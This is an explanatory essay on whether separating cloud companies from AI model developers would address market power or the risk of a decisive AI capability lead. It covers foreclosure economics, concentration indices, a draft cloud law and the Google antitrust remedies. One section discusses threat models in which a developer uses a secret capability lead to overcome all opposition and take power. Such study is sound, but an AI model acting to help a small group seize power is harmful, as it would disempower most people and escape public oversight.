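# Market power and decisive AI capability as the harms that separating the AI stack might prevent

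## The two harms and what structural separation changes

Structural separation bars a company active in one layer of an industry from owning a business in another. Several recent proposals would apply such a rule to artificial intelligence, where some companies design chips, rent out computing capacity and also train AI models. The usual reason is market power, which can raise prices, shut out rivals and hold back innovation. A second, growing worry is that a small group could control the single most capable AI system and use it to take political power. Both problems are called concentration, but a remedy for one may not remedy the other.

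### The AI stack and who owns it

A chatbot is an application built on a model, the trained program that produces its answers. Training, testing and running the model requires compute, the computing capacity provided by specialised chips in data centres. These layers make up the AI stack. *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) finds that each layer is increasingly concentrated. The dominant hardware companies are Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs).

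The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. All five except Meta rent part of their capacity to others through cloud businesses. The best-known model developers mostly rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceX both owns a model developer, SpaceXAI, and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

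The table compares each company's share of the cloud market with the compute that its own leading model developer used. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the cloud shares, which come from the market analysts Synergy Research Group and cover all cloud infrastructure, not only AI. The compute figures are Epoch's median estimates, expressed as equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100 chips, and some are very uncertain (Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million).

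| Company | Share of cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | Compute used by its own developer, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | no estimate |
| Microsoft | 19% | no estimate |
| Google | 16% | 1.58 million |
| SpaceX | 3% | 0.62 million |
| Anthropic | 2% | 1.19 million |
| OpenAI | about 1% | 1.74 million |
| Meta | no cloud business | 1.00 million |

A separation rule would affect these companies very unevenly. OpenAI would lose little, but Google designs its own AI chips, rents out compute, trains frontier models and puts them into its search engine, so separating the stack at almost any point would split the company.

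The alternative to separation is a conduct remedy, an order that changes how a company behaves without splitting it. Google, for instance, could keep both its cloud business and its AI laboratory but would have to rent chips to rival developers on the same terms as its own laboratory. Such an order leaves in place the motive to favour the in-house laboratory, which separation removes, so somebody has to keep checking that the company complies.

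Separation can also raise prices. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, cites a result from 1950 that a chain of monopolies, each selling to the next, charges more than one integrated monopolist would. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p, and production costs nothing. An integrated monopolist maximizes profit by charging 50 and selling 50 units. If it is split in two, the upstream firm charges 50 for the input, the downstream firm adds a margin of 25, and customers pay 75 for 25 units. The example exaggerates the danger because clouds and models each have several competing sellers, but separation by itself does not bring competition to either layer.

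### Market power and its three harms

Market power is the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing too many customers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) contains the standard argument for expecting it in AI. Training a leading model costs a great deal and each further use costs little, so the average cost falls as sales grow. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could.

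High prices are the first harm that economists look for, but so far model prices have fallen. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, estimates that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight. This is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly, at least for now. The brief cautions that its price figure is per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge. AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the cost of completing a task can rise even as the price per token falls.

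Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a route to customers, or worsening the terms on which they get it. The OECD is much more concerned about this harm and lists a version of it at every layer. Chip suppliers may give large buyers preferential access, cloud companies may bundle their own AI with other products, holders of data may sign exclusive deals, and applications may win customers through default settings. Separation is aimed most directly at this harm. A cloud company with no model of its own doesn't compete with model developers, so it has no rival developer to cut off, whether or not doing so would otherwise be profitable.

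Lost innovation is the hardest of the three to measure, because the evidence would be products that nobody made. A start-up that could not get chips in 2024 does not appear in any price index. An incumbent with captive customers also has less reason to improve its product, and price data do not show how much better that product might have been.

### Decisive strategic capability

The other harm, decisive strategic capability, is a narrower, AI-specific version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A participant in the online reading group behind KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) paraphrased Bostrom's term as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A developer's capability lead is the distance between its most capable system, released or not, and the next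 developer's. The capability is decisive when this lead is large enough for the developer to overcome all opposition, including a state's.

Whether an AI capability is decisive therefore depends on the opposition it would face, and a company can be far ahead of every competitor without being close to a decisive capability. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a similar point in the same discussion. He noted that even a thousandfold gain in productivity would leave a project with a billion-dollar budget smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing everyone else's. But he accepted that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

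Others argued about whether the United States could have used its monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945 to dominate the world. One participant thought it could. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing. Katja Grace, who ran the group, answered that even if the first view was right, the United States was a large fraction of the world, and a small group inside it would have had a much harder time. An AI company that wanted to take power would be in the small group's position, because it would first have to overcome its own government.

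A lead in AI capability is also only a means to power. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as requiring three things: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the result becomes entrenched. Among the ways of acquiring power, they distinguish uneven access to the best models, uneven access to hardware, and a developer selling its AI to everyone but capturing nearly all the economic gains. The last is an extreme form of market power, but a group could acquire power the first way without selling anything.

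### Why a concentration index cannot measure a lead

Competition authorities summarise how a market divides among sellers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A market with a single seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten developers holding 10 per cent each scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

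Now suppose that one of the ten trains a model two years ahead of the others and keeps it in-house. Market shares don't change, so the index stays at 1,000. Let $c_i$ be the capability of developer i's best system, and define the lead as the highest $c_i$ minus the second highest. The index and the lead have no inputs in common. In practice the two affect each other, because a developer that sells a much better model will probably gain customers. But the developer has the lead before it sells anything, and it may never choose to sell the model.

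The index also does not capture the effect of separating layers. If Google sold its cloud business to a new owner, that owner would hold 16 per cent of the cloud market and the score would not change. Splitting Amazon's cloud into two equal competitors would lower the score by 338 points (from 26² = 676 to 2 × 13² = 338), but that is a break-up within one layer. A high score in one layer is therefore not enough to justify separating layers, and the case has to rest on what integrated companies do to their rivals.

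Akimitsu calculated the index for the whole AI supply chain as of July 2026, and the scores are lowest where public debate is most intense. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, with three firms holding 63 per cent of the market. That score matches the sum of the squared shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google (29, 20 and 13 per cent) in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The method omits smaller providers, so the true figure is a little higher. The same calculation with shares for the third quarter of 2026 gives 1,293. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, scores 4,174, advanced chip packaging 8,100, and the most advanced lithography, where ASML has no competitor, 10,000. A rule that separated clouds from models would not change concentration in those last three markets.

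The index for developers of frontier models was about 490 in 2025, which is what some twenty equal developers would score. It is calculated from each developer's share of the 164 models released that year, not from sales or test results, so a developer that released ten middling models has ten times the share of one that released a single brilliant model. Akimitsu also does not state what qualifies a model as "frontier". The data come from Epoch AI, and *AI Models*, the documentation for its database, defines frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at the time of release. It seems unlikely that 164 models met that definition in one year, so the sample is probably broader.

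The same kind of count, grouped by the developers' nationality, gives a much higher index, which rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain because it rests on 23 models from part of the year. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which puts the index between 4,040 and 4,150. A good part of the rise since 2023 therefore comes from the 23 models counted in 2026.

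None of this is a good guide to who is ahead, and China is an example. Chinese developers had 48 per cent of the models in 2025, and in July 2026 they had about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average and never less than four.

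Measures of capability are the right place to look for a lead, and recent leads on them have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic overtook it in February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, which is a small gap. By comparison, the best models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points in 2026, which Epoch AI equates to about four months.

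These scores leave out unreleased models. The testing organisation METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Outsiders do not normally get that access, and without it they cannot tell how large the real lead is.

### Two companies, three questions

Amazon comes closest to having market power without a capability lead. It has the world's largest cloud business. A high share does not prove that it could raise prices, since big customers can bargain and new providers keep arriving, but if any cloud company could, it is probably Amazon. Its AI laboratory appears to be well behind those of Google and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Overcharging every customer for a decade would do a great deal of harm, but it would not by itself give Amazon the most capable AI. If Amazon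 had to sell the laboratory, it would have less reason to mistreat rival developers but would still be the largest cloud company.

The opposite case would be a developer with a few hundred staff that rents all its compute, sells a little specialised software, and has just secretly finished a model a year ahead of anyone else's. A competition authority would find a negligible market share and no objectionable prices. A separation rule would not affect the company, because it owns nothing in any other layer. The example is extreme, since none of the four developers that METR visited has sales this small, but a large developer could also hold such a lead in secret.

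The two harms do meet in places. A company that controls scarce compute can help decide which developer gets ahead, and the OECD counts selective access to the most capable models as a form of foreclosure. A remedy for market power might then do something about a lead as well. Whether it does has to be worked out case by case, and for any proposal, ruling or precedent that comes down to three questions:

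1. Which harm does it name: market power, or control of the most capable system?
2. What would separation change about who owns each layer, what those owners gain by favouring one developer, and who can get compute?
3. Would the leading developer still be ahead afterwards, counting the models it has not released?

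## The proposal to separate cloud companies from model developers

The most detailed proposals for separating the AI stack would split cloud companies from model developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing capacity to model developers, but they also build their own models, invest in developers and sell applications. A developer that rents capacity from one of them therefore buys its most important input from a competitor.

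Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made the general case for regulating the AI industry early. The two law professors think rules set in advance work better than antitrust suits, which come after the damage. They answer the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate by arguing that, although the products change quickly, the industry's basic structure of a few chip companies and three large clouds is fairly stable. They propose structural separation as one of several tools, along with duties to treat customers equally, price regulation, publicly owned alternatives and rules that make services work together.

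### A draft law for the cloud

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) includes a draft federal law that would separate cloud companies from model developers. Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. The law would apply to any company that rents out computing infrastructure, or platforms on which customers build and run software. Starting twelve months after the law passed, such a company could not own a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software sold as a service. It could still use AI to run its own data centres, provided it didn't offer that AI to customers.

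The ban also covers the cloud company's owner, so Amazon could not keep its cloud in one subsidiary and its AI laboratory in another. Amazon's online shop uses AI too, so in practice Amazon would have to give up its cloud business. The two companies could not share directors, staff or contractors afterwards.

Much of the integration between clouds and developers comes from investments, which the draft also covers. It defines control as at least 25 per cent of a company's stock, profits, assets or board seats. A smaller stake still counts if it gives the investor competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy. Ramzanali reports that Microsoft had a claim to 49 per cent of OpenAI's future profits up to a cap, which would have counted as control. Google's parent, Alphabet, held 14 per cent of Anthropic, and the legality of that stake would have depended on whether it gave Google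 such information or influence.

The draft sets no minimum size for the companies it covers, so it might cover model developers that Ramzanali presumably wants to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI already appear in cloud market statistics with small shares. If hosting customers' software made them platform providers, the law would forbid them to own their own models.

The draft also exempts private clouds, meaning data centres that a company uses only for itself. Ramzanali accepts that this leaves some integration in place and gives Meta as an example. But the exemption would also let Google sell the business that rents capacity to others, keep the data centres that its own laboratory needs, and go on training models on its own chips.

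Duties of equal treatment go with the separation. A cloud company could not discriminate between similar customers in access, price or quality of service, and it would have to publish its prices and its rules for refusing or prioritising orders. The draft specifically bans:

- volume discounts and free credits;
- bundles of cloud services with unrelated products;
- fees for moving data to another provider;
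- priority for affiliated companies when capacity is short;
- the use of customers' confidential information for other business decisions.

Federal agencies and state attorneys general could enforce these rules, and injured companies could sue for three times their losses. Ramzanali thinks the measures would work best together but that each would also work alone.

*Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, an undated policy page from the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, lists a wider range of possible splits. It doesn't give thresholds or deadlines, and the consequences in the right-hand column are inferences from who owns what today.

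| Possible split | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies may not compete in foundation models (large general-purpose models) | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX choose between their clouds and their models |
| Big technology companies must sell their clouds | Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep their models and rent compute |
| Model developers may not enter other AI markets | OpenAI probably cannot own both its models and ChatGPT |
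| Chip designers may not invest in AI developers | Nvidia can no longer buy stakes in developers that use its chips |
| Big technology companies may not own energy companies or data centres | Google and Meta lose even the compute that only they use |

The ban on owning data centres goes much further than Ramzanali's draft, because it would cover the private compute that he exempts. The AI Now Institute would combine such splits with closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships and advance rules against companies favouring their own products. It says it is concerned about the abuse of dominance in the AI supply chain and in energy.

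### What these proposals mean by security

Narechania and Sitaraman list economic harms including high prices, poor quality, copying of customers' products, purchases of potential rivals, and lock-in, which makes it expensive to change supplier. Ramzanali lists similar harms. But they also claim that concentration threatens national security, which sounds closer to the danger of a small group taking power.

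The security arguments for separation concern a different danger from decisive AI capability. Ramzanali describes two risks. The first is dependence on cloud providers. Cloud failures have grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, and Russian hackers exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's cloud to get further into American government networks. The second is rivalry with China, since an inefficient cloud market could slow American AI. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the failure of a sole supplier could damage critical infrastructure and the wider economy. In all of these cases the state suffers from a breakdown, a foreign attack or slow progress, rather than from someone using a superior AI system to overcome it.

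Separation would do little about outages, because if Amazon sold its cloud, the same customers would still depend on the same data centres. Ramzanali's rules on moving data and running software across several clouds would help more, because a hospital could switch to another provider when one failed.

Narechania and Sitaraman come closer to addressing political power when they discuss democracy. They worry that a few AI companies will have too much influence over what people read and hear, on top of the political influence that wealth brings. A company could have that sort of influence with a popular but second-rate model. Ramzanali also quotes the legal scholar Lina Khan's list of reasons for separation, which includes preventing excessive concentration of power. He considers all of her reasons relevant to the cloud but doesn't describe how anyone would use a cloud company to seize power.

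### When cutting off a rival pays

The economic case for separation depends mainly on foreclosure, such as a cloud company with its own model refusing to serve a rival developer. A hypothetical example shows when the company would gain by refusing.

1. The cloud company sells the rival $1bn of compute a year at a 30 per cent margin. Refusing to sell costs it $300m in profit.
2. The rival has $2bn of revenue. Without the compute it cannot serve its customers properly, and 40 per cent of that revenue, $800m, moves to the cloud company's own model.
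3. The cloud company earns a 50 per cent margin on the new revenue, which is $400m.

Refusing therefore raises its profit by $100m. In general, let $C$ be the rival's spending on compute and $m_c$ the margin on it, $R$ the rival's revenue, $s$ the share that moves, and $m_d$ the margin on the in-house model. Refusing pays when

$$s \cdot R \cdot m_d > C \cdot m_c$$

With these numbers, refusing to sell breaks even if 30 per cent of the rival's revenue moves to the cloud company. If the rival can easily rent elsewhere and only 10 per cent moves, the cloud company would gain $100m and lose $300m by refusing, so it keeps selling.

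The cloud company doesn't have to refuse outright to serve a rival developer, either. It would earn exactly as much by raising the rival's bill by $100m and continuing to sell. A developer with a good product might well pay, so foreclosure can take the form of a higher price without any refusal.

Separation removes the $400m, because a cloud company that doesn't develop models has no model for the rival's customers to switch to. When compute is scarce, refusing to supply the rival costs a cloud company nothing, because it can immediately resell the capacity at the same price. Even a small shift of customers to its own model then makes refusal worthwhile, as long as it has the capacity to serve them.

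| Situation | Cost of refusing | Gain from refusing | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated, spare compute | $300m | $400m | +$100m |
| Separated, spare compute | $300m | 0 | −$300m |
| Integrated, scarce compute | 0 | $400m | +$400m |
| Separated, scarce compute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When compute is scarce, a cloud company that has been separated from its model developer will sell to whichever developer pays most. Competing developers are better off than they would be with a supplier that had a reason to shut them out, but they might still not get any chips.

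After separation, the two companies could also make a private deal to deny a rival compute. Suppose the independent model business would still gain $400m if its rival lost its compute. It could pay the cloud company $350m to refuse the rival, and each would be $50m better off. When compute is scarce, a much smaller payment would be enough. The duty of equal treatment is meant to stop such deals, so it is needed even though separation removes the conflict of interest within the company. Still, regulators can find and ban a contract between two companies more easily than they can detect a quiet decision within one.

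There is some evidence that this happens. Ramzanali cites an inquiry by the American competition authority, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a major AI partner. Cloud companies also gave better prices to developers in which they had invested. One incident doesn't show how common the practice is, but it fits the scarce case in the table. The favoured developer was a partner, so a rule that covered only wholly owned laboratories would not have applied.

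Foreclosure can also work in the other direction, when a cloud company controls the route to customers. According to Ramzanali, in August 2025 the big clouds' built-in model menus offered the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only if the cloud company had a financial stake in the developer. Customers could run almost any model outside those menus, but this took more effort.

### If only one developer can afford the best model

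Suppose that separation ended all of this. The model layer might still end up with a single dominant company, because of the natural-monopoly argument that Vipra and Korinek make. If initial training costs $F$ and each use costs $c$, one developer serving $Q$ uses spends $F + cQ$. If $n$ developers each train an equally good model and share the same customers, they spend

$$nF + cQ$$

Every additional developer therefore adds another training cost, $F$, without serving anyone new. The same model can also write code, check contracts and answer medical questions, which spreads the training cost over many industries. However, Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models less capable than the leading ones.

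The argument's strength depends on the size of $F$ relative to the market. They cited an estimate that Google's first Gemini model cost $630m to train, when the whole market for such models was worth about $3bn a year. Five developers spending that much on training would have used up all the revenue. They also cited a trend of training costs tripling every year. But a market that grows as fast as training costs can keep supporting several developers, which may be why the OECD's count of developers offering the best quality at some price has risen.

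If the argument holds, separation would change who owns the monopolist but would not end the monopoly. An independent developer with the only top model could overcharge its customers just as a Google subsidiary could. Splitting it into several developers would mean paying for the same training several times. Governments have traditionally regulated the prices of natural monopolies and required them to serve everyone on equal terms, and Narechania and Sitaraman propose both.

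Separation could make concentration worse. Ramzanali objects that cloud profits let the parent companies steer the AI market, but those profits also help pay for more than one frontier laboratory. If separation cut off that money, fewer companies might be able to afford the next model. The risk depends on how easily laboratories could raise money elsewhere.

### The efficiency objection

Money is also central to the opposing case. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that partnerships between cloud companies and model developers are mostly a sensible division of labour. He mainly criticises the investigations that competition authorities opened into such partnerships, but much of his argument would also apply to a law that banned them.

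Barnett describes partnerships in which developers contribute ideas and skilled researchers, and cloud companies contribute capital and data centres. Microsoft committed about $13bn to OpenAI when OpenAI was losing money and had no proven business model, a risk he doubts venture capitalists would have taken. He thinks that without Microsoft, OpenAI might have remained fairly obscure and Google would have had one fewer strong competitor. If regulators obstruct these partnerships, frontier development may become concentrated in the few companies that can pay for it themselves.

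This is a good argument about how OpenAI got started, but a weaker one about what developers need now. In Barnett's own table of Microsoft's investments, Microsoft was the only investor in OpenAI's $10bn funding round in 2023, while the rounds of 2024 and 2025 had 15 and 16 investors. A young developer without revenue may still need a cloud company's money, so a ban on such investments could protect today's leading developers from new competitors.

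Barnett also points out that the partnerships are not exclusive. OpenAI at first had to use Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 Microsoft instead got the right to be offered the business first, and it lost that right in October 2025. OpenAI has since bought compute from Oracle, Google and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and it licensed its chatbot to Apple. It has also undercut Microsoft's prices for AI products. Barnett puts Microsoft's entitlement at 20 per cent of OpenAI's profits until 2030, well below Ramzanali's figure, and says it carries no voting rights.

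In the worked example, this means that $s$ is small, because a developer with several suppliers loses few customers when one of them refuses to sell. That is convincing for OpenAI, but less so for a start-up that has just lost its place in the queue for chips, since permission to buy elsewhere doesn't help when nobody else has chips to spare. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and OpenAI's obligation to use Microsoft's cloud ended the following January. Both changes came after American, British and European authorities had begun inquiries, so it is hard to know what Microsoft would have done without them.

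An older theoretical objection comes from economists associated with the University of Chicago, who argued that a monopolist in one layer can already collect the full monopoly profit there, so it gains nothing by taking over the next. In the worked example, a cloud company facing a better developer would do best to charge it more and keep it as a customer. Integration would then usually serve another purpose, such as lowering costs or removing a second profit margin. Barnett accepts that there are exceptions. If a newcomer has to enter two layers at once to compete, integration can shut out a developer that is as good as the incumbent or better. His example is Microsoft's campaign against the Netscape browser in the 1990s. He doubts that the facts in AI are similar, but stresses that his conclusions are tentative.

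Companies can sometimes share costs without shared ownership. A separated cloud company could still sign a ten-year contract to build data centres for a developer. Microsoft designed one of its AI chips with OpenAI, a company it had invested heavily in but did not own. In Ramzanali's draft, the bans on volume discounts and free credits would hinder such cooperation most. A large, predictable order is cheaper to serve than many small ones, and credits have been part of major investments in AI companies.

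In reply to the efficiency objection, Ramzanali argues that break-ups may increase the companies' value. Customers who distrust a cloud owned by a competitor might buy from an independent one, and investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. If so, it is odd that the owners have not already split the companies up. Either they are mistaken, or integration is worth something to them. Some of that value could come from lower costs and some from favouring the companies' own products, but share prices reflect only the total.

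### Why more competition can lower quality

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how regulation affects consumers in such a chain. In it, one provider supplies an AI model to two companies that adapt it for their own products, much as the legal-software companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters adapt OpenAI's. The provider charges for fine-tuning (further training on a company's own data) and for each use afterwards.

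Company $i$ chooses an amount of data $V_i$, which gives its product the quality $q_i = \alpha + V_i$, where $\alpha$ is the fixed quality of the provider's original model. Demand for the product, sold at price $p_i$ against a competitor $j$, is

$$d_i = 1 + (q_i - p_i) + \theta_p(p_j - p_i) + \theta_q(q_i - q_j)$$

The parameters $\theta_p$ and $\theta_q$ measure how strongly customers react to differences in price and in quality. Preparing the data costs the company $c_V V_i^2$, and processing it costs the provider $c_F V_i^2$. The provider sets its charges first, then the companies choose their data, and finally they set their prices. Both companies end up making the same choices, and the benefit to consumers beyond what they pay comes to

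$$CS = (1 + \alpha + V - p)^2$$

Stronger price competition reduces the companies' profit on each sale, which gives them less reason to spend on fine-tuning. The provider partly offsets this by charging less for it. Consumers therefore gain from a lower price only if quality falls by less. Qian and colleagues find that consumers gain when the combined cost $c_F + 2c_V$ is above a certain level and lose when it is below. Subsidies for compute are worth their cost to the public only when that combined cost is low, and then only at moderate rates. Some of the paper's policy advice reverses these conditions. Stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers and the provider, but it reduces the two companies' profits.

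None of these policies is structural separation. In Qian and colleagues' model, the provider owns the compute on which it fine-tunes and runs its AI models, so there is no boundary between cloud and model developer. The provider also has no application of its own, so it has no reason to cut off a customer. Qian and colleagues do show that a policy can lower prices and still leave consumers worse off. Because the researchers hold $\alpha$ fixed, their results don't apply to a race for the best model.

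### The three questions

All these proposals name market power, especially foreclosure, as the harm. The political harm they discuss is the influence of rich companies, and they hardly mention control of the most capable system. Bills before Congress may name other harms.

Separation would force Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX to choose between renting out compute and developing models. The remaining cloud companies would have no in-house laboratory to favour, and small developers would get published prices and some protection against losing their place in the queue. But small developers would not necessarily get more compute. Ramzanali's draft doesn't limit how much one customer may rent, and a developer that orders a hundred times as much as another may not count as a similar customer.

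The leading developer would almost certainly still be ahead on the day the law took effect. OpenAI or Anthropic might lose an investor but would keep its released and unreleased models, its researchers and its compute contracts. Google could keep both its laboratory and the private data centres that supply it. Over several years, fairer access to compute might help other developers catch up. But if Google sold its laboratory, one of the leader's strongest competitors would lose its guaranteed supply of chips and money, and the lead could grow.

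Ramzanali's draft would also do nothing to reveal a secret lead. It would have the Commerce Department complete a 2024 rule requiring cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers, but delete the provisions on reporting the training of large AI models. Some civil society groups had objected that this reporting was impractical and did not address a proven risk.

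## The Google cases and what a US court can order

American courts can already break up companies that violate the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law since 1890, without a new statute like Ramzanali's draft. Two federal judges recently could have broken up Google but didn't. One had found that Google illegally kept monopolies in internet search and search advertising, and the other had found illegal monopolies in the technology that places advertisements on websites. Google owns businesses in nearly every layer of the AI stack, so the two cases are a good guide to what existing law could do about that.

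### What the government asked for and what it got

For more than a decade, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. It paid more than $26bn in 2021. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google's exclusive agreements had kept rivals from the best routes to users, and so from the queries they needed to improve their search engines.

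That November the Department of Justice and a group of states asked the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default placement and share data with rivals. Under their proposal, Google might later have had to sell Android, its phone operating system, too. The proposal would also have banned Google from holding a stake in any "rival query-based AI product" (quoted in ITIF, 2024), so Google would probably have had to sell its shares in Anthropic.

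The request to ban Google from owning stakes in AI companies would have split the AI stack more directly than any other request, but it lasted less than four months. An AI company in which Google had invested told the court in February 2025 that a forced sale would depress its market value and strengthen its much larger rivals, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The government dropped the request in March. The Department of Justice wrote in its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that the ban could "cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". It still worried that Google would use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of new investments instead. Google could keep its existing stakes, including the one in Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan*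 (2025).

Mehta refused to impose even the notice requirement. He reasoned in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that Google's violation had not involved any acquisition or joint venture, so the requirement was unrelated to it. Companies already have to report large deals (above $126.4m in 2025), so his refusal matters mainly for smaller deals and for partnerships in which nobody buys anything.

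The advertising case was closer to what advocates of separation worry about. Google owned two neighbouring layers: AdX, an exchange that auctions advertising space, and DFP, the software websites use to manage that space. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken the law, partly by tying the two together. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX, but in September 2026 she refused, calling divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She also rejected a demand that Google publish the code that decides its auctions, according to her order, which PPC Land quotes.

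| Remedy | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Chrome | Search | Refused |
| Sell Android if competition has not revived after five years | Search | Refused |
| Stop paying for default placement | Search | Refused for now |
| Sell stakes in AI companies | Search | Withdrawn by the government |
| Give notice of new AI investments | Search | Refused |
| End exclusive distribution contracts | Search | Ordered |
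| Share search data and supply search results to rivals | Search | Ordered in narrower form |
| Sell AdX | Advertising | Refused |
| Connect AdX and DFP to rivals' tools | Advertising | Ordered |

The Department of Justice (2026) presented the advertising ruling as a victory. Brinkema had accepted, over Google's objection, that ending a monopoly is a proper aim of a remedy, and she banned Google from favouring itself in its bidding. But the two federal antitrust agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still ahead.

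### AI made the search order both wider and milder

No witness at the 2023 search trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Mehta wrote that the technology's arrival "changed the course of this case", and it did so in two opposite ways.

Mehta extended the order to chatbots. Google had argued that the remedies should leave them alone because they were outside the markets it had monopolised. Mehta applied a test from the earlier litigation against Microsoft and concluded that chatbots could do a similar job to search engines and had a reasonable chance of loosening Google's hold on search. For six years, Google therefore cannot sign exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini chatbot, and AI developers, like rival search engines, can apply for its search data.

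Mehta settled the details in the *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) issued with the final judgment that December. An AI product counts only if answering questions on a wide variety of topics is among its main functions. The AI inside Google Photos does not count, and presumably neither would a model Google used only for its own research. Rivals who want the data must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security, and show every year that they still plan to compete with Google.

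Competition from AI also made Mehta more cautious. He accepted that a ban on default payments might open up the search market, but he feared that it would hurt phone makers and small browser developers that depend partly on those payments from Google. He was more willing to risk leaving the payments in place because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might challenge search. This was a forecast, and he found that AI had not yet changed the search market much. Microsoft had added AI to its search engine, Bing, and as far as he knew had gained no market share. He said he would reconsider the ban if competition did not recover.

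Mehta called the AI field highly competitive because new companies kept arriving and the lead in quality kept changing hands. He did not base this judgment on market shares, which were highly concentrated. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 it had about 85 per cent of the US market, Gemini had 7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude had 3 per cent, which puts the concentration index near 7,300. A Google witness testified that no model ever showed a significant lead over the others, but this is good evidence only about products on sale.

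These remedies would probably not have done much to change who has the best AI. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that selling Chrome would move 7 per cent of the search market from Google to its rivals. Google would still have had its AI laboratory, chips and data centres. The payment ban might even have helped Google, which paid Apple about $20bn in 2022. If Apple had kept Google as the default without being paid, Google could have spent that money on AI.

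Data sharing helps other developers' chatbots give accurate and current answers. But Mehta expected OpenAI, among others, to qualify for the data easily, and OpenAI had the top score on Epoch AI's capability index in September 2026. A remedy for Google's market power could therefore help a developer that is already ahead.

### The test for monopolisation and for a break-up

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court set out two things that the government must prove:

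1. The company has monopoly power in a defined market.
2. It gained or kept that power by shutting out competitors, as opposed to having "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

In the search case, Google's share grew from 80 per cent in 2009 to 89.2 per cent in 2020. The unlawful conduct was its exclusive contracts.

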